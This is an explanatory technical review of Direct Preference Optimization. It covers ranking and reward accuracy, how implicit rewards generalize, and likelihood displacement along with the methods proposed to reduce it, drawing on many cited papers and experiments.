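Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked how often the rankings of 1,000 training pairs flipped. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were initially ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that the reference policy already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The pairs with large reference errors tended to have much longer responses than the easy pairs.

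Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is ill-suited to producing correct rankings. Early stopping seems to be at least as important a cause of the errors. When each pair has one label, infinite margins minimize the loss and would put every training pair in the right order, but training stops long before that point because the model would otherwise overfit. The runs therefore reveal little about the optimum.

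### Does a correct ranking matter?

Ranking accuracy partly measures length, since longer responses tend to be less probable and preferred responses are usually longer. This probably explains why accuracy can fall below 50%, but not why length-normalized accuracy is only 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues report both versions but are wary of the normalized one because it is unclear how to sample from length-normalized probabilities. They consider the plain ranking more important in practice than reward accuracy, since a model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference model's.

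The probability of one particular response is a poor guide to what a model tends to write. Suppose a prompt has a million good answers, each with a probability of 0.0000009, and one curt, bad answer with a probability of 0.1. The model gives a good answer 90% of the time, yet it ranks every good answer below the bad one. To make the model rank them all correctly, training would have to push the bad answer's probability below one in a million, which would benefit users very little.

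Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either, and their experiments give a good reason not to. They compared it with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to another model's. GPT-4 judged 500 responses from Pythia-2.8B at various points in DPO training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still going down.

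Chen and colleagues then multiplied the reference term c in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A small factor makes wrong rankings easier to correct because it weakens the reference policy's influence. With factors of 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together. With smaller factors, the model's weights moved further from their starting point, and ranking accuracy rose while win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the margins too much damages abilities the model acquired in pre-training. The experiment used one small model and one automatic judge, but it suggests that training for ranking accuracy alone would produce worse responses.

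### The implicit reward on new pairs

Reward accuracy is closer to what the DPO loss trains, and it allows a direct comparison with RLHF's reward model. DPO's implicit reward and RLHF's explicit reward model can be trained from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The explicit model uses one added layer to turn the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, a long list of numbers, into a score. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues left open how the two would compare on unfamiliar data.

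Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models. They trained both kinds from three open models on each of three datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of runs, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

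A DPO model's implicit reward can rank pairs more accurately than an explicit reward model on the dataset both were trained on, yet less accurately on others. When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model on that dataset (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on the others (66.3% to 68.3%). Sometimes the implicit reward did better on other data too. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, its implicit reward beat the explicit model by 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

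Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found larger differences with a clearer pattern. They trained both kinds of reward from six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The two training sets were UltraFeedback, a large set of chat responses labeled by GPT-4, and RewardMATH, a set of solutions to math problems. The accuracies below are averages over the six models.

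| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

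The implicit reward generalizes badly when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. When the subject changes, it does about as well as the explicit reward or better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this second result to future work.

On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues measured a deficit of less than 3 points, while Razin and colleagues measured one of more than 10. Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward, which might explain some of the gap, but the two papers also used different base models.

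### Why wording misleads the implicit reward

Razin and colleagues explain the pattern by working out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response. In the simplest case, where responses are one word long, suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". The gradient raises the network's score for "Yes", lowers its score for "No", and leaves the scores of all other words alone. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" therefore stay equal, and the model can only guess between them. Razin and colleagues prove this for training that adjusts only the last layer, which turns representations into token probabilities. In the same setting, an explicit reward model can correctly rank "Sure" above "Never" if the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes".

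The implicit reward can rank longer responses less accurately than chance. Under the same assumption, each token of a new response interacts with each token of the training responses. Where the tokens match and their contexts are similar, the new response's reward moves in the same direction as the training response's. Where the tokens differ but either would fit the context, the reward tends to move in the opposite direction, because raising one token's probability tends to lower the other's, so a paraphrase of the preferred response can lose reward.

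Razin and colleagues produced an extreme form of this effect in an experiment with full training. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models of about a billion parameters to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, scoring disagreement above agreement in nearly every pair.

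They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward has a harder job because the same model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. Recognizing good responses evidently doesn't require the ability to write them. The model could not produce a single correct route, yet its implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%.

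Two other differences between the rewards did not explain the gap. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference policy from the implicit reward. It also remained when they trained the explicit reward on the representations of all the tokens in a response, which the implicit reward in effect uses.

These results affect DPO itself as well as the use of its reward for labeling. When the implicit reward misranks a new pair, training has shifted the policy's odds toward the worse response. Whether a more accurate explicit reward model leads to a better policy in RLHF is a separate question.

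### Does a low loss guarantee correct rewards?

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) reports more recent measurements. Its "ranking accuracy" compares scores, which for DPO are implicit rewards, so it is a form of reward accuracy. Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, ranked 76.6% of test pairs correctly when the two responses differed clearly in meaning, 71.6% when they were closer, and 59.0% on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on a different dataset, got 77.4% of the clearer pairs and 72.7% of the closer ones right. Both models date from 2024. Their scores are far above the roughly 40% in Chen and colleagues' table, but they measure something different, so they aren't evidence that DPO has become better at ranking.

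Mohri and Zhong also prove a theorem that seems to leave DPO with no guarantee. An algorithm cannot easily minimize the number of wrongly ordered pairs directly, because that number changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. DPO instead minimizes a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if bringing it close to the lowest value that the available models can reach also brings the number of wrongly ordered pairs close to its lowest value.

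The theorem rules out any such guarantee for a class of models that meets three conditions. For any given pair of responses, some model in the class must order the pair correctly. Some model must also give every response the same score. Finally, for any tolerance, however small, there must be a pair of responses whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance under every model in the class. Mohri and Zhong have near-synonyms in mind for this last condition, and they argue that neural networks meet it because such networks are continuous functions.

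One pair of responses is enough for the proof. Suppose everyone prefers the second response, but no model can separate the two implicit rewards by more than 0.01. The lowest possible loss is then 0.688, and a model that reaches it has an error rate of zero. A model that scores both responses equally has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but its error rate is 100% because the proof counts a tie as an error. Reducing the 0.01 limit toward zero brings the two losses closer together without changing either error rate.

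In their abstract, Mohri and Zhong go further and claim that the error can remain high even if the loss falls to zero. That does not follow, and it is false for the DPO loss. Any pair whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.693, so the share of such pairs cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.07 allows at most about 10%. In the proof's example, the loss stays close to 0.693, so a developer would see that the model had learned almost nothing. Mohri and Zhong themselves prove that driving the loss to zero eliminates the errors on a finite dataset with consistent labels that the model can fit. But a low loss does not guarantee ranking accuracy. A pair with a loss of 0.01 is still misranked if the reference policy favored the wrong response by 50 nats and β is 0.1.

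To fix this, they subtract a margin from the difference in implicit rewards, so the loss stays high until the preferred response leads by more than the margin. They describe this as necessary for consistency. But their guarantee for the new loss includes an extra term for how far the models fall short of the margin. In the one-pair example, that term is close to 1, so the guarantee again permits an error rate of 100%.

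SA-DPO, the method derived from this, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. It improved Llama-3-8B's reward accuracy on all three groups of UltraFeedback pairs, to 79.0%, 73.4% and 70.0%, compared with 76.6%, 71.6% and 59.0% for DPO. SimPO, an earlier method with a fixed margin and no reference policy, scored between the two. An automatic judge also preferred the responses of Qwen trained with SA-DPO to those of Qwen trained with DPO 58.5% of the time.

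The reason for the improvement is less clear. SA-DPO is supposed to help by requiring a smaller margin between near-synonyms. But on 100 pairs with the same meaning and slightly different wording, its average margin was about 6.3, compared with about 1.7 for DPO. Plain DPO has no required margin to relax, so some other difference in training must have caused the larger margins.

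## Why does the preferred response become less likely during DPO training?

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response's log-probability rises relative to the dispreferred response's, even if both responses become less likely. An update can widen this gap by making the dispreferred response less likely. Because both responses depend on the same network parameters, the update often makes the preferred response less likely too.

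*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines this effect, called likelihood displacement, as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data while training reduces the preference loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, and the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 nats on average, while that of dispreferred responses fell by 26.35. A fall of 11.9 nats makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, but spread evenly over a hundred tokens, it lowers each token's probability by only about 11%.

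A pair with exactly these changes has the same loss as a pair whose preferred response gained 1 nat of log-probability and whose dispreferred response lost 13.45, because the margin grows by 14.45 nats in both cases.

### If every response had its own parameter

The loss permits the preferred response to fall, but this does not explain why it falls. Suppose that each response to a prompt had its own logit, a score that the policy exponentiates and rescales to get a probability. The rescaling cancels in the margin:

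log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = z_w − z_l

A DPO step on this pair therefore raises z_w by some amount ε, lowers z_l by the same amount and leaves every other logit alone. For a small step,

change in log π(y_w|x) = ε · (1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x))

The bracketed term cannot be negative, so the preferred response gains probability. This also holds for larger steps, because no other logit rises. A response could still lose probability by losing other comparisons, as response A did at the exact optimum in the first section, but training on a single pair could not make that pair's preferred response less likely.

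*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends this to data with many comparisons. Under its theorem, which leaves out interactions between responses, a training step raises a response's probability exactly when the response wins more often in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict. Before training, the implicit rewards predict a 50% chance of winning for each response in a pair, so any response that won its only comparison should become more likely. In practice, many such responses become less likely, so the interactions must matter.

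### How a shared hidden state lowers both responses

A language model computes a logit for each token rather than for each response. At each position, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. Training changes both the token vectors and the hidden state that all tokens share.

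A three-token vocabulary is enough to show how the preferred response can become less likely. The hidden state starts at (−1, −1), and for simplicity, training changes only the hidden state.

| Token | Vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.42 | −1.5 | 0.35 |
| Dispreferred | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.16 | −3 | 0.08 |
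| Other | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.42 | −1 | 0.57 |

The margin grows fastest when the hidden state moves along the preferred vector minus the dispreferred one, which is (−1, 0). With β and the learning rate both at 1, one DPO step moves the hidden state to (−1.5, −1). The margin rises from 1 to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474, but the preferred token becomes less likely. The two vectors point the same way and the dispreferred one is longer, so the hidden state moves away from both. Both tokens lose probability to a token outside the comparison.

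Even with these vectors, the preferred token's probability would rise to 0.67 if the token vectors also trained at the same learning rate, because the preferred token's vector would move toward the hidden state. Displacement occurs when the indirect decrease through the hidden state outweighs this direct increase.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for a single pair of one-token responses. The preferred token's likelihood tends to fall more when its vector has a large inner product with the dispreferred token's vector, and when other likely tokens have vectors that align with the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. The other tokens whose vectors align best with this difference gain the most.

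This could explain why probability sometimes moves to a token with the opposite meaning. Token vectors tend to represent meanings as directions, so the vectors for "No" and "Never" probably share a component that represents negation. Subtracting one from the other removes much of that component, and the resulting vector may align better with "Yes" than with "No".

### Experiments with one-token answers

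Razin and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt asked the model to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one pass through the data, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability at any point in training, averaged over the ten runs, so the probability may have been higher when training ended.

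| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
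| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred token's probability falls by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens have opposite meanings, the lost probability mostly goes to the preferred answer with different capitalization or spacing. When they have similar meanings, some of it goes to the opposite answer. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely in both models the table shows for this pair. The pattern was similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

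Displacement occurs in these experiments even though each uses only one prompt and one pair of single-token responses. It therefore does not require long responses or conflicts between training examples.

### A similarity score for longer responses

In a longer response, the network produces a new hidden state for every token, but all positions share the same token vectors. A training step changes these vectors in proportion to the hidden state at each position, so the effect of one position on another depends on the inner product of their hidden states. The update for the preferred response raises its probability, while the update for the dispreferred response lowers that same probability to the extent that the two responses' hidden states are similar.

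Razin and colleagues turn this into a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let P be the sum of the hidden states from which the network predicts the preferred response's tokens, and D the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

CHES = P · D − P · P

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The exact theorem multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked, and set them all to 1 in the score.

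The theorem treats every hidden state as a free parameter and assumes infinitely small training steps. In a real network, one update changes the hidden states for many texts at once, so the score needed an experimental test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five groups of 512 pairs, centered on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO, and did this three times.

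The order of the groups matched the theory exactly. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, and in the low-scoring groups it rose. Results were similar on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO. Razin and colleagues also ranked the pairs by two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. Neither measure predicted displacement, and the preferred responses became more likely in almost all the groups chosen this way.

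However, CHES depends heavily on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between different responses' hidden states were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to P · D. Suppose every hidden state were the same unit vector. A pair with 100 preferred and 150 dispreferred tokens would score 5,000, and a pair with the lengths reversed would score −7,500. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response. Neither of the two rival measures is the difference in length, so comparing CHES with them doesn't show how much of its success comes from similarity.

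The later paper *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also relies on similarity, but it treats two responses as similar when they are about equally likely under the reference model. It gives these pairs special treatment and reports changes in the likelihoods of individual pairs that are consistent with less displacement. This does not confirm the theory behind CHES, because two unrelated answers can be equally likely.

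### Edit distance, capacity and the number of pairs

According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that displacement can occur when the two responses differ by only a few tokens. But ranking pairs by edit distance did not predict which preferred responses became less likely, as it should have if a small edit distance were the main cause. Displacement also occurs in the one-token pairs, even though "No" and "Never" share no tokens. So displacement doesn't require near-identical responses, though they may still cause it.

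Tajwar, Singh and colleagues proposed a combination of causes in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They expect preferred responses to become more likely when the model has plenty of capacity, the dataset is small and the two responses in each pair are clearly different. Otherwise, they expect the probability taken from dispreferred responses to go to responses outside the data.

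Tajwar and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem, using IPO. With few prompts, preferred responses became more likely and dispreferred ones less likely, but with more prompts, both became less likely. They then used DPO to train Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, which made both responses less likely, and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which made only the dispreferred response less likely and the preferred one more likely. They attribute the difference to Mistral's larger size and to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses, which come from models of different ability. But the two runs also differ in their starting model and data, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

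The one-token experiments show that the preferred response can become less likely even without limited capacity or multiple training pairs. Llama-3-8B has ample capacity to learn a single preference between two tokens, yet the probability of the preferred token fell to 0.03. The experiments don't rule out the claim about similar responses, and the theory behind CHES is a more precise version of that claim.

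Additional pairs can still make displacement worse. Suppose another prompt has a similar hidden state, and its pair trains the model to prefer A to B. That update also makes A more likely and B less likely on the first prompt. If A was already more likely than B on that prompt, A gains more probability than B loses, and the first prompt's preferred token loses probability. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the two prompts' preferences do not conflict. The effect is more obvious when one prompt's preferred token is the other's dispreferred token.

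In Kim and colleagues' experiment with a language model, one training step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, as their theorem predicts. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. But one step on the whole dataset made many of the preferred responses less likely. They attribute this to correlations in meaning between responses in different pairs. These results do not conflict with the one-token experiments, which measured the worst point of a whole training run instead of a single step.

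### A reference policy that already fits the preferred responses

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the choice of reference policy makes implicit rewards decline during training. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and then use it as the reference for DPO. Suppose that fine-tuning worked perfectly, so that the reference policy's distribution matched that of the preferred responses in the data. The average change in their log-probability would then be

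average of log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Fine-tuning has already made the preferred responses as likely as they can be on average. Their average log-probability relative to the fine-tuned model starts at zero, and any change to the policy's distribution lowers it because KL divergence is never negative.

The argument does not depend on network geometry, and it predicts more displacement after more fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, confirmed that the likelihoods of both responses fall more when the initial fine-tuning lasts longer. But Tajwar and colleagues point out that the argument's exact condition rarely holds, yet preferred responses often become less likely anyway. Displacement also occurs in the one-token experiments without initial fine-tuning, so initial fine-tuning is not a necessary cause.

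The identity also doesn't explain a fall as large as the one from 0.99 to 0.03. A preferred token with a probability of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, but training could have kept its probability there and lowered the dispreferred token's.

### The squeezing effect

To find out where the lost probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including the original pair and paraphrases of both responses. All of them became less likely during DPO. Paraphrases of the preferred response fell faster than the preferred response itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the dispreferred one.

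They then recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in the preferred response. Over eight epochs, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90. The model was assigning more probability to the tokens it already ranked highest, which were often not the tokens in the preferred response.

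Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and attribute it to the part of the update that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response. For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, where the second is preferred and the third dispreferred. The table shows how a small training step changes each token's log-probability, in units of the step size.

| Token | Pushing the dispreferred token down | Pushing the preferred token up | Both |
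|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely (0.90) | +0.09 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| Preferred (0.09) | −0.72 | +1.64 | +0.92 |
| Dispreferred (0.01) | −1.80 | +0.72 | −1.08 |

Pushing down the dispreferred token is enough by itself to raise the probability of the most likely token and lower that of the preferred one. The push raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. The effect is stronger when one token already dominates and when the dispreferred token is very unlikely. Responses written by people or other models often contain tokens that are very unlikely under the model being trained.

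As the last column shows, the preferred token also receives an upward push, which is larger here than the loss from squeezing. Razin and colleagues prove that the push always makes up for this loss when there is one prompt, each response is a single token and the hidden state stays fixed. Squeezing therefore cannot cause displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland derived it.

The one-token experiments are even harder to explain by squeezing. In most of them, the preferred token started with a probability of 0.96 or more, so it was already the most likely token. Squeezing should have raised its probability, but the probability fell, which suggests that changes in the hidden state mattered more.

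But the proof does not rule out squeezing in ordinary training. With several prompts or longer responses, different positions share the same token vectors, so an update at one position can lower the probability of a preferred token at another even if the hidden states stay fixed. In fact, the terms behind CHES come from updates to the token vectors. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses a model with fixed hidden states, on the grounds that several of the model's predictions also appear in real fine-tuning. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren also still attributes the fall in both responses' probabilities to squeezing.

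### Later tests of squeezing

If squeezing is severe because dispreferred responses are unlikely, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland did this by first fine-tuning on both responses in each pair. During DPO, the probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less probability.

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the test on Pythia-410M. The additional fine-tuning reduced the average fall in the log-probability of unrelated responses from 27.55 nats to 20.27. But preferred responses fell by 12.2 nats, slightly more than the 11.9 under ordinary DPO. The additional fine-tuning apparently weakened squeezing without helping the preferred responses, which is hard to explain if squeezing is the main reason they fall. However, this result comes from one small model.

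A second intervention gave more support to the squeezing explanation. Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push against a dispreferred response once it had become very unlikely. Preferred responses then gained 1.2 to 1.3 nats of log-probability on average. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also attributes the problem to dispreferred responses that are already unlikely under the model. It argues that although the DPO loss's gradient shrinks at large margins, it often still pushes too strongly against such responses.

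Both squeezing and the similarity theory could explain these findings, because a weaker push against the dispreferred response also spills over less onto the preferred one. Both could also explain the time course in *ACPO* (2026), another study of image-and-text models. Under DPO, the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined, most clearly after step 1,000. Squeezing should get worse as dispreferred responses become less likely, but the spillover can also change as the network's hidden states shift.

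The two theories differ more clearly over which responses become more likely. Under squeezing, the gains go to responses that were already most likely. As this predicts, the most likely tokens gained 5.85 nats in total in Mouiche and Bahi's ordinary DPO run. Under the theory based on token vectors, the gains go to tokens that align with the difference between the preferred and dispreferred ones, whether or not they were likely before. This can explain why "Yes" becomes more likely when a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never". For whole responses, though, the theory's prediction depends on coefficients whose signs Razin and colleagues could not determine in general, so developers cannot yet use it to predict whether a paraphrase or the opposite answer will gain.

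## When does likelihood displacement do harm, and what prevents it?

Likelihood displacement does harm when probability moves from the preferred response to worse ones. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", moving probability from "No" to the same word with a space in front is benign, and moving it to "Yes" is catastrophic.

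A model's behavior depends very little on the probability of any one long response, so displacement matters mainly when it also lowers the probability of other responses of the same kind. A chat prompt usually has many good answers, and an update that lowers the probability of one can easily raise that of others. The risk is greater when the acceptable answers all resemble one another, as refusals do. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes displacement as concentrated on outlier tokens. If one token of a preferred response falls from a probability of 0.1 to one in a million, the response's log-probability falls by 11.5 nats, even though the model may only be using a different word at that point.

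### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each response a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

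After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training was meant to preserve helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

Training on pairs of two refusals reduced refusal rates, and so did training on pairs of two non-refusals in a separate run. The first result fits the theory well, because lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers the probability of similar ones. The second is harder to explain by displacement alone, since the probability lost by a compliant answer could have gone to refusals. But the preferred response in those pairs is also compliant, so training may have encouraged compliance directly.

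The damage did not occur with every dataset of refusals. When Razin and colleagues used human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates did not drop.

### Mathematics has few right answers

A math problem usually has one right answer, so when a correct solution loses probability, a wrong one can easily gain it. Correct and incorrect solutions may also share much of their text. If two solutions are identical up to the first mistake, the shared steps have the same probability in both and cancel out of the DPO loss, so the loss does not stop those correct steps from becoming less likely.

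Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested a remedy on Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems from a dataset called GSM8K, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then added the log-likelihood of the preferred response, divided by its length in tokens, to the DPO loss:

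L = L_DPO − α · log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w|

The table gives accuracy on the test problems after one round of training, with α = 1.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Imitation of the model's correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

Preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO but not with the added term. Plain DPO still improved accuracy by 6 points despite this displacement. The added term's 11-point advantage may not come entirely from preventing displacement, because the term also trains the model to imitate correct solutions, which helps by itself. Imitation alone also made incorrect solutions more likely, which may be why the combination did better than either part. Imitating the preferred solutions first and then running plain DPO gave an accuracy of only 60.3%.

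### How the remedies work

A small DPO step on a single pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. The first term is the direct push upward. The second is the spillover from pushing the dispreferred response down, and the preferred response becomes less likely if the spillover is larger. CHES, the similarity score from the last section, estimates the spillover minus the direct push. The remedies strengthen the direct push, weaken the spillover, or remove the pairs in which the spillover is large.

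An added likelihood term strengthens the direct push on the preferred response and, unlike DPO's own push, does not fade as the margin grows. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the DPO loss initially gives the log-probability of a 100-token preferred response a weight of 0.05, and the likelihood term gives it 0.01. The two weights are equal once the implicit rewards predict the preference with 90% confidence, and after that the likelihood term's weight is larger. Like the pre-training term in InstructGPT, the likelihood term also changes the optimum.

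DPOP, a method from Pal and colleagues, makes the extra push conditional. It subtracts the following penalty from the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss:

λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)))

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference policy. Below that level, the preferred response's log ratio counts 1 + λ times as much as the dispreferred one's.

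DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, proposed, weakens the spillover by multiplying the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = − average of log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − f · β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

With f = 1/(1 + λ), DPO-Shift gives the two responses the same relative weights as DPOP does below the reference level, but it applies them throughout training. The margin is smaller because the loss penalizes dispreferred responses less. The researchers checked both effects on test pairs from UltraFeedback, using Llama-3-8B before preference training. A factor below 1 would help the preferred response in 71.4% of pairs and slow the growth of the margin in 81.7%. When they tried a factor of 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

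Filtering removes the pairs with the most spillover and leaves the loss unchanged. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Adding a likelihood term also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. High-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals, so a developer who already has refusal labels could find many of the harmful pairs without computing a score.

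Filtering on this scale discards most of the data, and Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that difficult pairs are still useful. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with clearly different quality ratings, then trains the model to imitate the preferred responses in the remaining pairs. It did better than DPO on three chat benchmarks, but this is only weak evidence about displacement. Two responses can have nearly equal ratings without being similar, and labels for closely rated pairs are often unreliable, which could hurt DPO even without displacement. In their paper on zeroth-order alignment, Chen and colleagues also keep ambiguous pairs but use them as comparison signals instead of training on them directly with a DPO-style loss.

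### A loss from a different divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, from February 2026, replaces the KL penalty. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of t log t over responses from the reference policy. For any single response, t log t is lowest when t is about 0.37. But lowering the probability of some responses raises the probability of others, so the average cannot fall below zero.

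The paper proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the policy can reduce the penalty by making all those responses less likely. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimum gives each response in the data at most 37% of its probability under the reference policy.

The new loss, SquaredPO, comes from the function ½(log t)². This function is lowest at t = 1, so the loss no longer favors lowering the probabilities of the responses in the data. The function is not convex, but the paper shows that a DPO-style derivation does not require convexity. Under this theory, a minimum at t = 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but the paper does not prove that it is sufficient.

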